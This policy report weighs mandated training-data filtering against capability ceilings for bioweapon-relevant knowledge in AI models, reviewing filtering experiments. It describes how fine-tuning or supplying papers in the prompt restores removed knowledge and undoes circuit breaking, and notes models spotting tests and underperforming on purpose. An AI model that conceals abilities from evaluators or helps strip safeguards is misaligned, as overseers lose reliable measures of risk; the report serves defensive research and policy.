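# Requiring data filtering or limiting capabilities: two ways to regulate hazardous knowledge in AI models

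## Requiring a method or limiting a result

A government that wants to reduce a hazard can order firms to take a particular measure, or it can set a result they must reach and let them decide how. Regulators of pipelines, power plants and cars have long used both approaches. Governments now face the same choice with artificial intelligence, where a specific but serious worry is that a general-purpose language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A law could require developers to remove dangerous text from the material a model learns from, or it could limit what the finished model can do on a test and let developers decide how to meet that limit.

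The worry has some basis, though nobody knows how large the risk is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The survey adds that it is hard to tell how much material obstacles still hold novices back.

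### How a model learns, and where a filter acts

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (weights, or parameters) that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers collect text from web pages, books, scientific papers and forums, then pretrain the network to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in each passage. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples, which for a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The model learns chemistry as a by-product of predicting chemistry texts, not from facts that developers enter one at a time. That knowledge is stored somewhere in its weights, and researchers who try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject have so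 far struggled to do it robustly.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that models retain information that recurs in the training corpus but may learn rare information only partly or not at all. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) adds that weakly encoded facts are harder to retrieve. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks when models learn and forget individual facts, reports that they acquire facts fastest in the last stretch of training. If hazardous facts behave like other facts, a filter can do some good even if it misses some copies of a dangerous passage, but a fairly small amount of text that gets past the filter late in training could do more harm than its volume suggests.

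After pretraining, developers post-train the model by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of examples and rewarding the answers that people prefer. This teaches the model to hold a conversation and to refuse harmful requests. But a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still have knowledge about them, and a little more fine-tuning can make that knowledge accessible again.

Developers filter pretraining data, removing chosen kinds of text from the corpus, before they train a model on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for dual-use biology, meaning biology that serves both medicine and weapons. They had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple text search of the whole corpus then found that about 91.6 percent of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. The rest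 could go to a classifier, a small model that the team had trained on some 198,000 documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and from everything else. The classifier scores each document, and the developer sets the score above which documents are removed. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the main model.

Data filtering is harder at full scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cost, filtering errors, the many languages of the internet, and the fact that a text's harmfulness depends on context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work on pretraining data as a powerful way to control what a model can do, but a challenging one because the datasets are as big as the web.

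A capability evaluation tests what a model can do or help a person do. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that subject experts wrote on topics such as dual-use virology and reverse genetics. The questions are harmless in themselves and serve as a proxy, on the assumption that a model that answers them well probably has more dangerous knowledge too. How much ability a test reveals depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw it out through better prompts, tools such as web search, or further training on the subject. The International AI Safety Report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than they did, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

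All of this becomes more pressing when a developer publishes the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, define an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. They also point out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. It loses these controls once the weights are public, and anyone with the skill and the computers can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. O'Brien and colleagues note that existing protections of this kind consistently fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. This explains the interest in models that never learned the material, which resisted fine-tuning for far longer in their experiments.

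### Planning, acting and output

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work that they target. A firm plans, acts and then produces outputs, which include both the goods it sells and harms to others, such as smoke or injuries.

A technology-based standard, also called a design standard or prescriptive standard, intervenes at the acting stage by requiring a specific method or device. A performance standard intervenes at the output stage by setting a measured result and leaving the method to the firm. A capability ceiling, a level of dangerous ability that a model may not exceed when tested, is a performance standard. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage by requiring the firm to analyse its risks, write a plan and, usually, follow it.

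American pipeline rules contain all three, and the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on high-hazard industries, explains why. Engineers understand how buried steel corrodes, and a low-voltage current prevents it almost anywhere, so the federal regulator requires operators to install that protection. To keep pipes from bursting, the regulator sets a formula for the maximum safe pressure, and a designer can trade steel type against wall thickness to stay within it. The risk that a farmer or builder will hit a pipe with a machine varies from place to place, so each operator has to write its own damage-prevention programme as well as use a call-before-you-dig system.

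Planning rules vary widely in how much they require of companies. Under the American food-safety rules that Coglianese and Lazer describe, a meat processor must find the points in its process where contamination could occur, set a limit for each one, monitor them and correct any breach. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but does not require them to carry it out.

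### When each type works

Coglianese and Lazer observe that any type of rule would work if learning and enforcement took no resources. A government could write an infinitely detailed technology standard and revise it whenever the technology changed. In practice, governments need resources to learn anything, and firms usually understand better than officials how their own actions lead to harm and have little reason to share what they know. Two conditions then determine which type of rule is workable.

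The first condition is whether the government can cheaply measure the social output, or a proxy that is well correlated with it. If it can, performance standards will generally achieve the same benefit at a lower cost, because each firm can choose the cheapest way to comply. The second condition is whether firms are similar and their technology is stable. If so, a regulator can find a good method once and require everyone to use it. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest theoretical case for management-based regulation where both kinds of rule work poorly, because measurement is expensive and firms vary or change fast. They call its benefits only potential, however, because a regulator still has to get firms to take the public goal seriously when they plan and then to carry out their plans.

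Language models only partly satisfy the uniformity condition. At any given time, most frontier developers pretrain transformers on web-scale text, but methods keep changing. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents in 2025, and by January 2026 *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* described a filter that works on individual tokens. According to the International AI Safety Report, capability gains have also come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A rule about the pretraining corpus would not cover either source of gains. A statute requiring the 2025 method might have looked dated within months.

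A footnote in Coglianese and Lazer's article implies that a regulator can meet the measurement condition by measuring inputs, as long as they closely predict the output. For example, a regulator can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel burned, without a detector on every chimney. If training text predicted dangerous ability as reliably, inspecting the corpus would be as good as testing the model, and it would matter little whether the rule required filtering or limited capabilities. Training text does not yet predict ability that well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that a filter has approved, and whether filtering one domain damages ability in another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes that developers may therefore be unable to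 choose safeguards in advance by how well they expect them to work, as safety engineers ordinarily do.

Lawmakers have nevertheless used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for a model's ability. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and US Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds at 10<sup>26</sup>. These thresholds determine which models get extra attention but do not limit what a model may know.

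### Means or ends, micro or macro

The three-way division has no obvious place for a court that makes a firm pay after an accident. Its vocabulary is also confusing, because some regulators call management rules "performance-based". When the US pipeline regulator asked the National Academies to compare rules for preventing rare disasters, the committee set the old labels aside. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, another chapter of the 2018 report, classifies rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they target one contributor to the problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro).

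American carmakers must meet hundreds of micro-level safety standards on lighting, braking, stability and so on, each aimed at one factor in crashes. The agency that sets these standards also has a macro-level rule for fuel economy. It sets an average for a maker's whole fleet, and the maker can adjust weights, engines and the mix of models as it likes. The regulatory examples in the table below come from the committee, and the AI entries are additions.

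| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Install a particular type of valve; build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel. AI: filter the training corpus | Pass a test for shock resistance; keep sulfur dioxide emissions below a set level. AI: stay under a capability ceiling |
| Macro | Analyse threats and risks; establish and run a safety management programme. AI: write and follow a safety framework, if the law requires one | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards; avoid a transportation accident. AI: liability for harm that a model helps to cause |

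A safety framework is a document in which a developer describes how it will manage risk as its models improve. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated one. The committee counts only binding commands as regulation, so a voluntary framework is not on the grid until a law requires it. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls when a model crosses them. These thresholds are not ceilings, because crossing one does not by itself forbid the model.

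Liability targets the harm directly and needs no routine inspection, because a catastrophe is hard to hide. According to the committee, its weakness is that firms may discount a disaster they do not expect, or count on insurance and bankruptcy to limit what they pay. Open weights add a problem that the committee had no reason to consider in 2018. Tse and colleagues note that a developer cannot trace who uses a downloaded model or attribute a given misuse to its source. Even after an obvious catastrophe, a court might therefore never establish that a particular model had contributed to it.

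Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI law should centre on management-based rules rather than either of the micro designs, partly because models with so many uses are hard to cover with uniform performance tests.

### Two illustrative clauses

The following two clauses are illustrations written for this report to give the discussion specific wording to examine. They don't come from any statute or bill. Both are deliberately short, to show the gaps a real drafter would have to fill.

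> *The filtering rule.* Before pretraining a general-purpose AI model, a developer shall remove from the training corpus any text that could help a person make a biological or chemical weapon.

> *The ceiling rule.* A developer shall not release a general-purpose AI model that scores above level L on the designated test of its ability to help a person make a biological or chemical weapon.

It is hard to decide which text the filtering rule covers. A paper on how a virus spreads between mammals could help a vaccine team or a bioterrorist. The decision becomes harder if a legislature extends the rule to hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. Even within biology, one team can build two quite different filters in good faith. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with a "strong" and a "weak" filter. Both used only the word list on the pretraining documents and removed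 8.42 percent of them. For the specialised, higher-quality text used at the end of training, the strong filter removed 9.36 percent of documents, while the weak one, which kept some of those documents if the classifier cleared them, removed 4.96 percent. The clause doesn't specify which filter would comply. It also doesn't clearly cover the data that a developer uses after pretraining, including synthetic text that other models generate.

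Filters also have a miss rate, the share of hazardous documents that get past them. Modern corpora hold at least hundreds of millions of documents. In an invented corpus of 500 million, of which 100,000 are hazardous, a filter that misses 5 percent of the hazardous documents leaves 5,000 of them in. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, it removes about 5 million harmless documents to catch 95,000 hazardous ones. Moving the threshold to reduce one error usually increases the other, so a drafter who wants few misses has to accept a large loss of ordinary science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also leaves to future research the question of how many hazardous documents a model needs before it learns something dangerous.

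Compliance is also easier to check when a rule requires a method. An offshore inspector with a checklist can see whether the right valve is in place, and can visit several platforms in a day. An inspector of AI developers could likewise confirm that a developer had a filter and ran it. To confirm that the filter caught what it should have, the inspector would need access to the training data and experts to label a sample of it, but developers disclose little about that data.

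The ceiling rule does not involve the training corpus, but it depends on a test. Multiple-choice questions are easy to run and repeat, but a good score shows that a model knows a subject, not that it can guide an amateur through laboratory work. Regulators would also have to decide whether the model may use outside sources during the test. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues lacked hazardous knowledge but could still use it when the researchers provided it. The same model might therefore pass without a search tool and fail with one.

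The result could depend just as much on how testers elicit the capability. For a closed model, they might reasonably stop at prompting, since that is most of what a user can do. For an open-weight model, they should also fine-tune, because anyone who downloads it can. The amount of fine-tuning matters too. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. A tester who stopped after 100 steps could approve a model that a determined group would later fine-tune past the ceiling.

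The margin between level L and the point at which experts expect real danger also has to be set. It must be wide enough to allow for errors in the test, weak elicitation, and whatever people add to the model after release. Tse and colleagues argue that evaluation triggers should be lower for open weights, because a closed model's access controls and safeguards reduce some of the risk and an open model has nothing comparable. If they are right, a single value of L for every model will be too strict for closed models or too lax for open ones.

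### Why a ceiling is a proxy too

A text leads to an attack through many steps: the document enters the corpus, the model learns from it, the model scores well on a test, the model gives a real person useful help, and that person obtains materials, succeeds and hurts people. The filtering rule regulates the first step. The ceiling rule regulates the third, the test score, which is closer to the harm but, like any evaluation result, does not measure it.

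Regulators of rare disasters face a similar problem. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese, a member of the National Academies committee, and Thomas Menzies, its staff director, point out how hard it is to show that the risk of a catastrophe has fallen when catastrophes hardly ever happen. A factory's emissions are easier to check, because a monitor in the smokestack can record them all year. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) reports on a workshop where officials and scholars distinguished standards based on actual measurements from those based on predictions, such as computer simulations of a nuclear plant. Several participants thought performance standards were much easier to operate when based on measurements. One warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets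 its own models in the way that suits it. A capability ceiling uses a measured score to predict what people will manage to do with an AI model, and most of the doubt is about that prediction.

The same workshop concluded that design and performance standards are better thought of as the ends of a spectrum, and the two clauses can easily move along it. If a legislature adds a maximum miss rate to the filtering rule and lets developers meet it with any technique, the clause becomes a performance standard for filters. If it instead sets the ceiling for open-weight models very low and requires heavy fine-tuning in the test, filtering may be the only technique that gets a capable model through. Developers would then have to filter, much as if the law had told them to. The National Academies make this general point about performance standards so strict that only one technology can satisfy them,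 though they add that a result-based rule still allows better technology later.

A legislature could also combine the two with an equivalency clause, which would require filtering by default but exempt any developer that showed an equal result by other means. This is appealing when the technology changes quickly. However, the regulator would still have to decide what counts as an equal result, so it would face all the same questions about tests, elicitation and margins for every developer that applied for an exemption.

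The two rules still differ in some ways. The ceiling rule can catch dangerous ability from any source, even if it emerges from harmless text. The filtering rule applies early, before a developer has trained a model for months that it may not be able to release, and a model cannot pass it by performing badly on purpose. But participants in the 2002 workshop observed that a prescriptive rule may hide its own weakness, because nobody has to find out what level of safety it delivers. A ceiling at least sets a number that people can dispute.

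### What to ask of each case

Other industries have been regulated by both kinds of rule for decades, and their records can answer some of the questions that theory leaves open. The first things to check in each case are whether anyone could measure the result and whether the quantity the regulator measured was closely tied to the harm. The National Academies warn of a "streetlight effect", in which regulators can end up policing whatever is easy to measure, even if it is not closely tied to the harm. This is a risk with WMDP-Bio scores, which are easy to measure.

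Where a rule required a method, it matters whether the method worked, for how long, and whether the requirement could be dropped once a better method appeared. A statute that requires a bad method protects no one and also removes the incentive to look for a replacement.

Firms usually know more than their regulators. The 2002 workshop framed this as a question of who "owns" the uncertainty: who picks the data, who runs the estimates and sets the safety margin, and whether the government has to wait for proof of danger before it acts. In AI, the developer has the corpus, the weights and most of the test results. A case in which the firm ran its own tests is therefore more informative about the ceiling rule than one in which an inspector could measure the result directly.

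Finally, once a rule applies to them, some firms innovate, while others design their products to pass the test without achieving the rule's purpose, as diesel engine makers did. Firms also find ways around management-based rules. The National Academies report that when American firms handling hazardous chemicals had to write risk plans, some of the smaller ones moved stock off-site to get below the threshold for regulation, and part of it ended up stored less safely than before.

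## What filtering achieves

The filtering rule makes sense only if filtering works, and much of the public evidence that it does comes from O'Brien and colleagues. A proper test requires training a language model from scratch several times, with and without the hazardous text. Few groups outside the large AI companies can pay for that, and the team's computing contract was $476,000.

### Training a model that never learned

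The team trained each model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a general collection of English web pages. The last 50 billion were half new web pages and half scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and question-and-answer text. The team deliberately included a lot of science in this last part so that an unfiltered model would do reasonably well on WMDP-Bio and filtering could lower its score. The baseline model trained on everything. For the others, the team removed whatever a filter flagged and repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the total the same.

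The filter's first stage is a list of 6,178 terms. Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, extracted candidate terms from papers on weapons-related biology and then checked each one for relevance. The team kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its appearances in their biology collection were in those papers. The list still contains many ordinary scientific terms, such as "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells". A document with two or more listed terms fails this stage.

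On a labelled test set, the list flagged 98 percent of the hazardous documents. The team then had Llama classify about 75,000 web pages that the list had flagged, and it classed only about 11 percent as hazardous. The second stage, the classifier, is meant to restore the other pages. The strong filter skips that stage and removed about 34.5 million web pages in pretraining. If Llama's classifications are right, it removed roughly eight harmless pages for every hazardous one.

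Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation for training, and the run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, so the extra computation is not much of an objection.

### What the filtered models knew

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models. Guessing would score 25 percent on either version of WMDP-Bio. In the second version, the researchers do not show the model the four options but calculate which one the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

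| Model | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | Four general tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The strongly filtered model does no better than chance when the options are hidden. Filtering barely changes general ability. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so the gain probably doesn't mean much.

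When the answer options are shown, the filtered models still beat chance by nine or ten points. Some of this may be real knowledge, but some of it comes from test-taking strategies. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the public version of WMDP-Bio. Three other language models answered 405 of its questions correctly without seeing the question. The team dropped those 405 questions before calculating the scores in the table for tests with options shown. On the full public test, the baseline scored 52.8 percent and the strongly filtered model scored 39.9 percent.

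Under the ceiling rule, a regulator who had designated the public test and set level L at 45 percent would have failed a program that knows no biology and always picks the longest answer, but passed the filtered model. The ranking of the two filters also depends on the version of the test. The strong filter does better on the full test and with the options hidden, while the weak one does better on the cleaned-up multiple-choice questions.

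### Putting the knowledge back

The more important result for open-weight models is that fine-tuning improved the filtered models but still left them well short of the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model for two passes through the papers from which the WMDP questions derive, or about 10,000 steps. They report that one such attack takes about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. It resisted ordinary prompting well, but fine-tuning quickly undid it, even when the new text was harmless Wikipedia articles. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection accidentally. The filtered models' scores did not change under the same fine-tuning.

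O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They consider the difficulty of finding good text to train on more important. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would need more expertise than that project did. The researchers also tried an attack using 80,000 of the documents that their own classifier had scored as most hazardous, and it worked less well than the attack using scientific papers. However, those papers come from PubMed, a public database of medical research, so the obstacle is mainly knowing which ones to choose.

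An attacker who already has the right document also doesn't need to fine-tune the model. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one twice, once alone and once with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, which is a reason to use both methods, but fine-tuning the model and then supplying the abstract defeated every combination the team tried.

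The researchers also expected that a model would be even harder to teach if it had first learned false biology, so they had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added the results to the final training mix. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. An earlier small-scale experiment at Anthropic had made the method look promising, and a legislature that required it at that point would have required something that didn't work.

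### A better classifier and a worse filter

Anthropic published its own filtering experiment in the same month as O'Brien's team. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team graded most of the methods by F1, which combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written definition of harmful content, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team scanned everything with the small model and also tried adding Claude as a second step.

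Models trained on data filtered by the version with Claude scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, though the filter was meant to lower those scores. Chen and colleagues suspect that this happened because they had graded the classifiers on AI-written documents, which differ from real web pages. The small model alone worked better, so they chose it.

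A maximum miss rate, discussed in Section 1, would turn the filtering rule into a performance standard for filters. This episode shows how such a standard could go wrong. A regulator who certified filters by their accuracy on a labelled sample would have ranked Claude first, but adding Claude to the pipeline cancelled the benefit.

The chosen filter reduced accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Anthropic describes this as a 33 percent reduction, since the score above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The drop is small in absolute terms, partly because the unfiltered model already scored close to chance. On the multiple-choice version in the table above, the same calculation gives a reduction of 42 percent for the strong filter and 50 percent for the weak one. Harmless abilities showed no significant drop. Anthropic did not test fine-tuning, so its results provide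 no evidence about open weights.

### What gets through

The example in section 1 counted the documents that a filter misses. A count of tokens gives a better idea of how much text the model still sees. Suppose a developer collects 10 trillion tokens and 1 in 100,000 of them is hazardous. That is 100 million hazardous tokens. If the filter catches 95 percent, 5 million remain:

10,000,000,000,000 × (1 / 100,000) × 0.05 = 5,000,000

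The hazard rate and catch rate are invented, but the corpus size is realistic. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens for Beam, an open-weight model. At the same rates, a corpus of that size would still contain about 12 million hazardous tokens after filtering. Five million tokens is about 800 papers, based on the average length of the papers O'Brien's team used for fine-tuning.

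Whether a model would learn anything from those 800 papers' worth of text depends on which text the filter missed. If the misses are random, every dangerous fact becomes about twenty times rarer in the corpus, and models learn rare facts poorly. But filters tend to miss particular kinds of text. O'Brien's labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers in English, so the team had a language model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles to teach the classifier other forms. A filter that caught 95 percent overall could still miss almost everything in one language or on one kind of forum, leaving that material almost as common in the corpus as before. A statutory miss rate given as a single average would not reveal this.

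### Three later methods

Developers have since tried several ways of dealing with the text that filters miss, and with the harmless text that they remove by mistake.

Filters can remove parts of a document instead of the whole. If a web page about farming contains two sentences about a pathogen, a document filter must either keep those sentences or discard the page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford trained a classifier to mark individual tokens. They either replaced the marked tokens with a placeholder or left them visible as context without training the model to predict them. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the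 computation. When they filtered whole documents, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

Token filtering is still sensitive to labeling errors. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold to remove more text, but this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

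*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that leaves the hazardous text in the training data. The method reserves a small share of the parameters in each layer for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on a passage labelled hazardous, only the reserved parameters change. When it trains on a passage labelled safe, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Passages with no confident label can change any of the parameters. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes the knowledge stored in them.

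The method's advantage is that it partly corrects for labelling mistakes. An unlabelled hazardous passage still mostly changes the reserved parameters, apparently because related knowledge is already there. The team trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish. When the labels missed some of the Spanish stories, the method kept out more Spanish than filtering did but weakened the model's English somewhat more. In a second test on Wikipedia's biology articles, it again gave a better trade-off than filtering but needed about 6 percent more computation to reach the same general ability.

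The most recent method trains the model against the unwanted material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first filter out the fifth of the corpus with the most medical content. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step on the most medical of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make the real next token less likely. At about 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. That is about 20 times the 0.10 million that a model with filtering alone needed. For their smallest model it was only 3 times as much, and the ratio rose with each increase in size.

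| Experiment | Largest model in the comparison | Subject withheld | Fine-tuning tokens to undo filtering | Fine-tuning tokens to undo the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Weapons-related biology | More than 300 million | None tested |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

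The estimates for plain filtering differ by a factor of at least 3,000, partly because O'Brien's team measured answers to exam questions, while the other two teams measured how well a model predicts text on the subject. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it can answer a hard question. The teams also used different corpora and model sizes, and nobody has separated these effects. A statute requiring models to withstand a given number of tokens of fine-tuning would therefore mean little unless it also specified the measure.

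The factor of 20 for DETER needs the same caution. Glarou and Jaggi point out that 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the tokens used in pretraining, and every method they tested failed within their attack budget. On medical questions, DETER's lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

### What a 2025 statute would have done to them

If a legislature had enacted the filtering rule in late 2025, just after the first results came out, a developer could probably have complied by replacing hazardous tokens with a placeholder. But if the statute had applied to whole documents, as the 2025 method did, the developer would have had to delete the rest of the page as well, losing the main advantage of token filtering. It is doubtful that the version of token filtering that leaves the tokens visible would have complied, because the text stays in the corpus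 and the model still processes it.

The method of Shilov and colleagues would plainly break the law because it requires training on hazardous text. DETER would break it too, on the natural reading that the training corpus includes everything the model trains on. The developer removes the most hazardous documents but later brings them back to train the model against them. Of these methods, the one that made knowledge hardest to restore in a direct comparison with filtering would have been unlawful.

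A legislature that required plain filtering in 2025 would have given up little so far, because none of the newer methods has yet worked on genuinely hazardous knowledge or on a model of commercial size. The method of Shilov's team resisted fine-tuning only about as well as the stricter of their two filters. DETER also works best on top of a filter, so developers would have kept some of what they built to comply. The requirement would do more harm later, because a company has little reason to scale up a safety method that it is not allowed to use in a product.

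Another reasonable argument for the stricter wording is that both methods require the developer to keep a sorted collection of the most dangerous text it can find. O'Brien's team chose not to release the documents their filter removed, even though the subject was only a proxy. But any classifier-based filter also produces such a collection before deleting it, so this is a security problem and does not justify banning the methods.

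A drafter could avoid most of these problems by requiring that the finished model contain no hazardous knowledge, instead of regulating its training data. But someone would then have to test the model for that knowledge, so the filtering rule would become a limit on capabilities, with the same testing problems.

### Rebuilding what the filter removed

Filtering removes facts from the training data, but a capable model may be able to infer some of them. Readers raised this objection when O'Brien's team first announced its results. Someone who understands chemistry well can work out much of how to make an explosive without reading about explosives. If a model can do the same, a developer would have to remove general chemistry or the ability to reason to make it safe, and nobody would want the resulting model.

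The strength of this objection depends on the kind of knowledge. Some dangerous knowledge follows from general principles, and filtering it out may only delay a model that reasons well. Much of biology does not. One sample question in WMDP-Bio asks which mutations appeared in a particular animal experiment, and a model cannot work out the result of an experiment it has never read about by reasoning alone. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that filtering works for scientific knowledge because such facts are precise and come from a small share of documents. So the objection is probably stronger for explosives and some chemistry than for virology. It would be stronger still for hacking, where a model that writes good software already has most of what it needs.

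The experiments cannot settle how well filtering works, because they used small models and nobody tested whether one could work out a missing fact by reasoning over many steps. Beam has more than 70 times as many parameters as O'Brien's models and trained on more than 40 times as many tokens. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They expect filtering to be useful even then, since a model that has to work out the missing material will write out long reasoning, which gives a monitor more to detect. This helps a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it doesn't help once people can download the weights.

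### O'Brien's second thoughts

In autumn 2026 O'Brien concluded that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt. The original paper described both weaknesses, but he now thinks they matter more. In a footnote in 2025, O'Brien and colleagues had argued that a model with a search tool would give an attacker limited help, since a person could use the same tool without the model. O'Brien now thinks he was judging by the chatbots of that summer. He already knows how to program, yet he gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. An agent that could read hazardous papers and plan laboratory work from them might likewise help someone who could have found the papers without it.

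He also thinks the paper was too optimistic. It emphasised what filtering could do, and he now wishes it had emphasised how an attacker would get around filtering. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. He thinks a robust open-weight model would be unable to learn the material or to reason about it when someone supplied it, and that building such a model is an unsolved scientific problem.

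The replies were mostly about what companies are doing. One reader asked which companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, because they had seen few developers of open models discuss it. Another argued that companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models, so it hardly matters if they oversell it. O'Brien disagreed, citing Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot as a model too capable to dismiss. Neither reply addresses his technical point, and the second doesn't help a legislator much, because a statute would cover developers of strong models as well as weak ones.

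His reassessment applies less to closed models, because a company that controls the prompt and the search tool can decide who may supply hazardous documents. O'Brien and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since a provider could connect a filtered model to a restricted biology database for trusted researchers and give everyone else the model without the database. Filtering is therefore more dependable when the developer has these other controls than it is for open-weight models, where it is most needed.

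### What counts as filtering

Developers rarely explain what their filters do. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large companies have mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the project, told Fortune (2025) that the companies "are incredibly secretive" because they worry about competitors and copyright claims. OpenAI does name hazardous biosecurity knowledge as a filtering target in the documentation for its open-weight model, gpt-oss.

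A duty to "filter harmful content" would do little to change this situation. A developer could remove pornography and people's home addresses, keep every virology paper, and truthfully report that it had complied. General descriptions of a corpus would not help an inspector much either. Reflection describes Beam's pretraining tokens as diverse, curated and high-quality, but such a corpus can still be full of virology. Beam's safety summary reports that the model refuses or deflects 88.9 percent of harmful requests. That figure measures behaviour, while the experiments above examine what remains when someone trains that behaviour away.

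The broad wording would also cover material for which filtering seems to work badly. O'Brien and colleagues tested some models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic text removed, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. This is probably because rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, does not depend on particular facts that a filter can withhold.

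The filtering rule in section 1 avoids the worst of this by naming biological and chemical weapons, but it would allow a much laxer filter than the two described there. O'Brien's team trained one model with the classifier's cut-off at 0.5 instead of the very cautious 0.0105 they used elsewhere. That filter removed 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the strong filter removed. To exclude a filter this lax, the rule would have to specify a maximum miss rate and a sample to measure it on. Given Anthropic's experience with Claude, that sample should consist of real web pages.

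## Two released models judged by both rules

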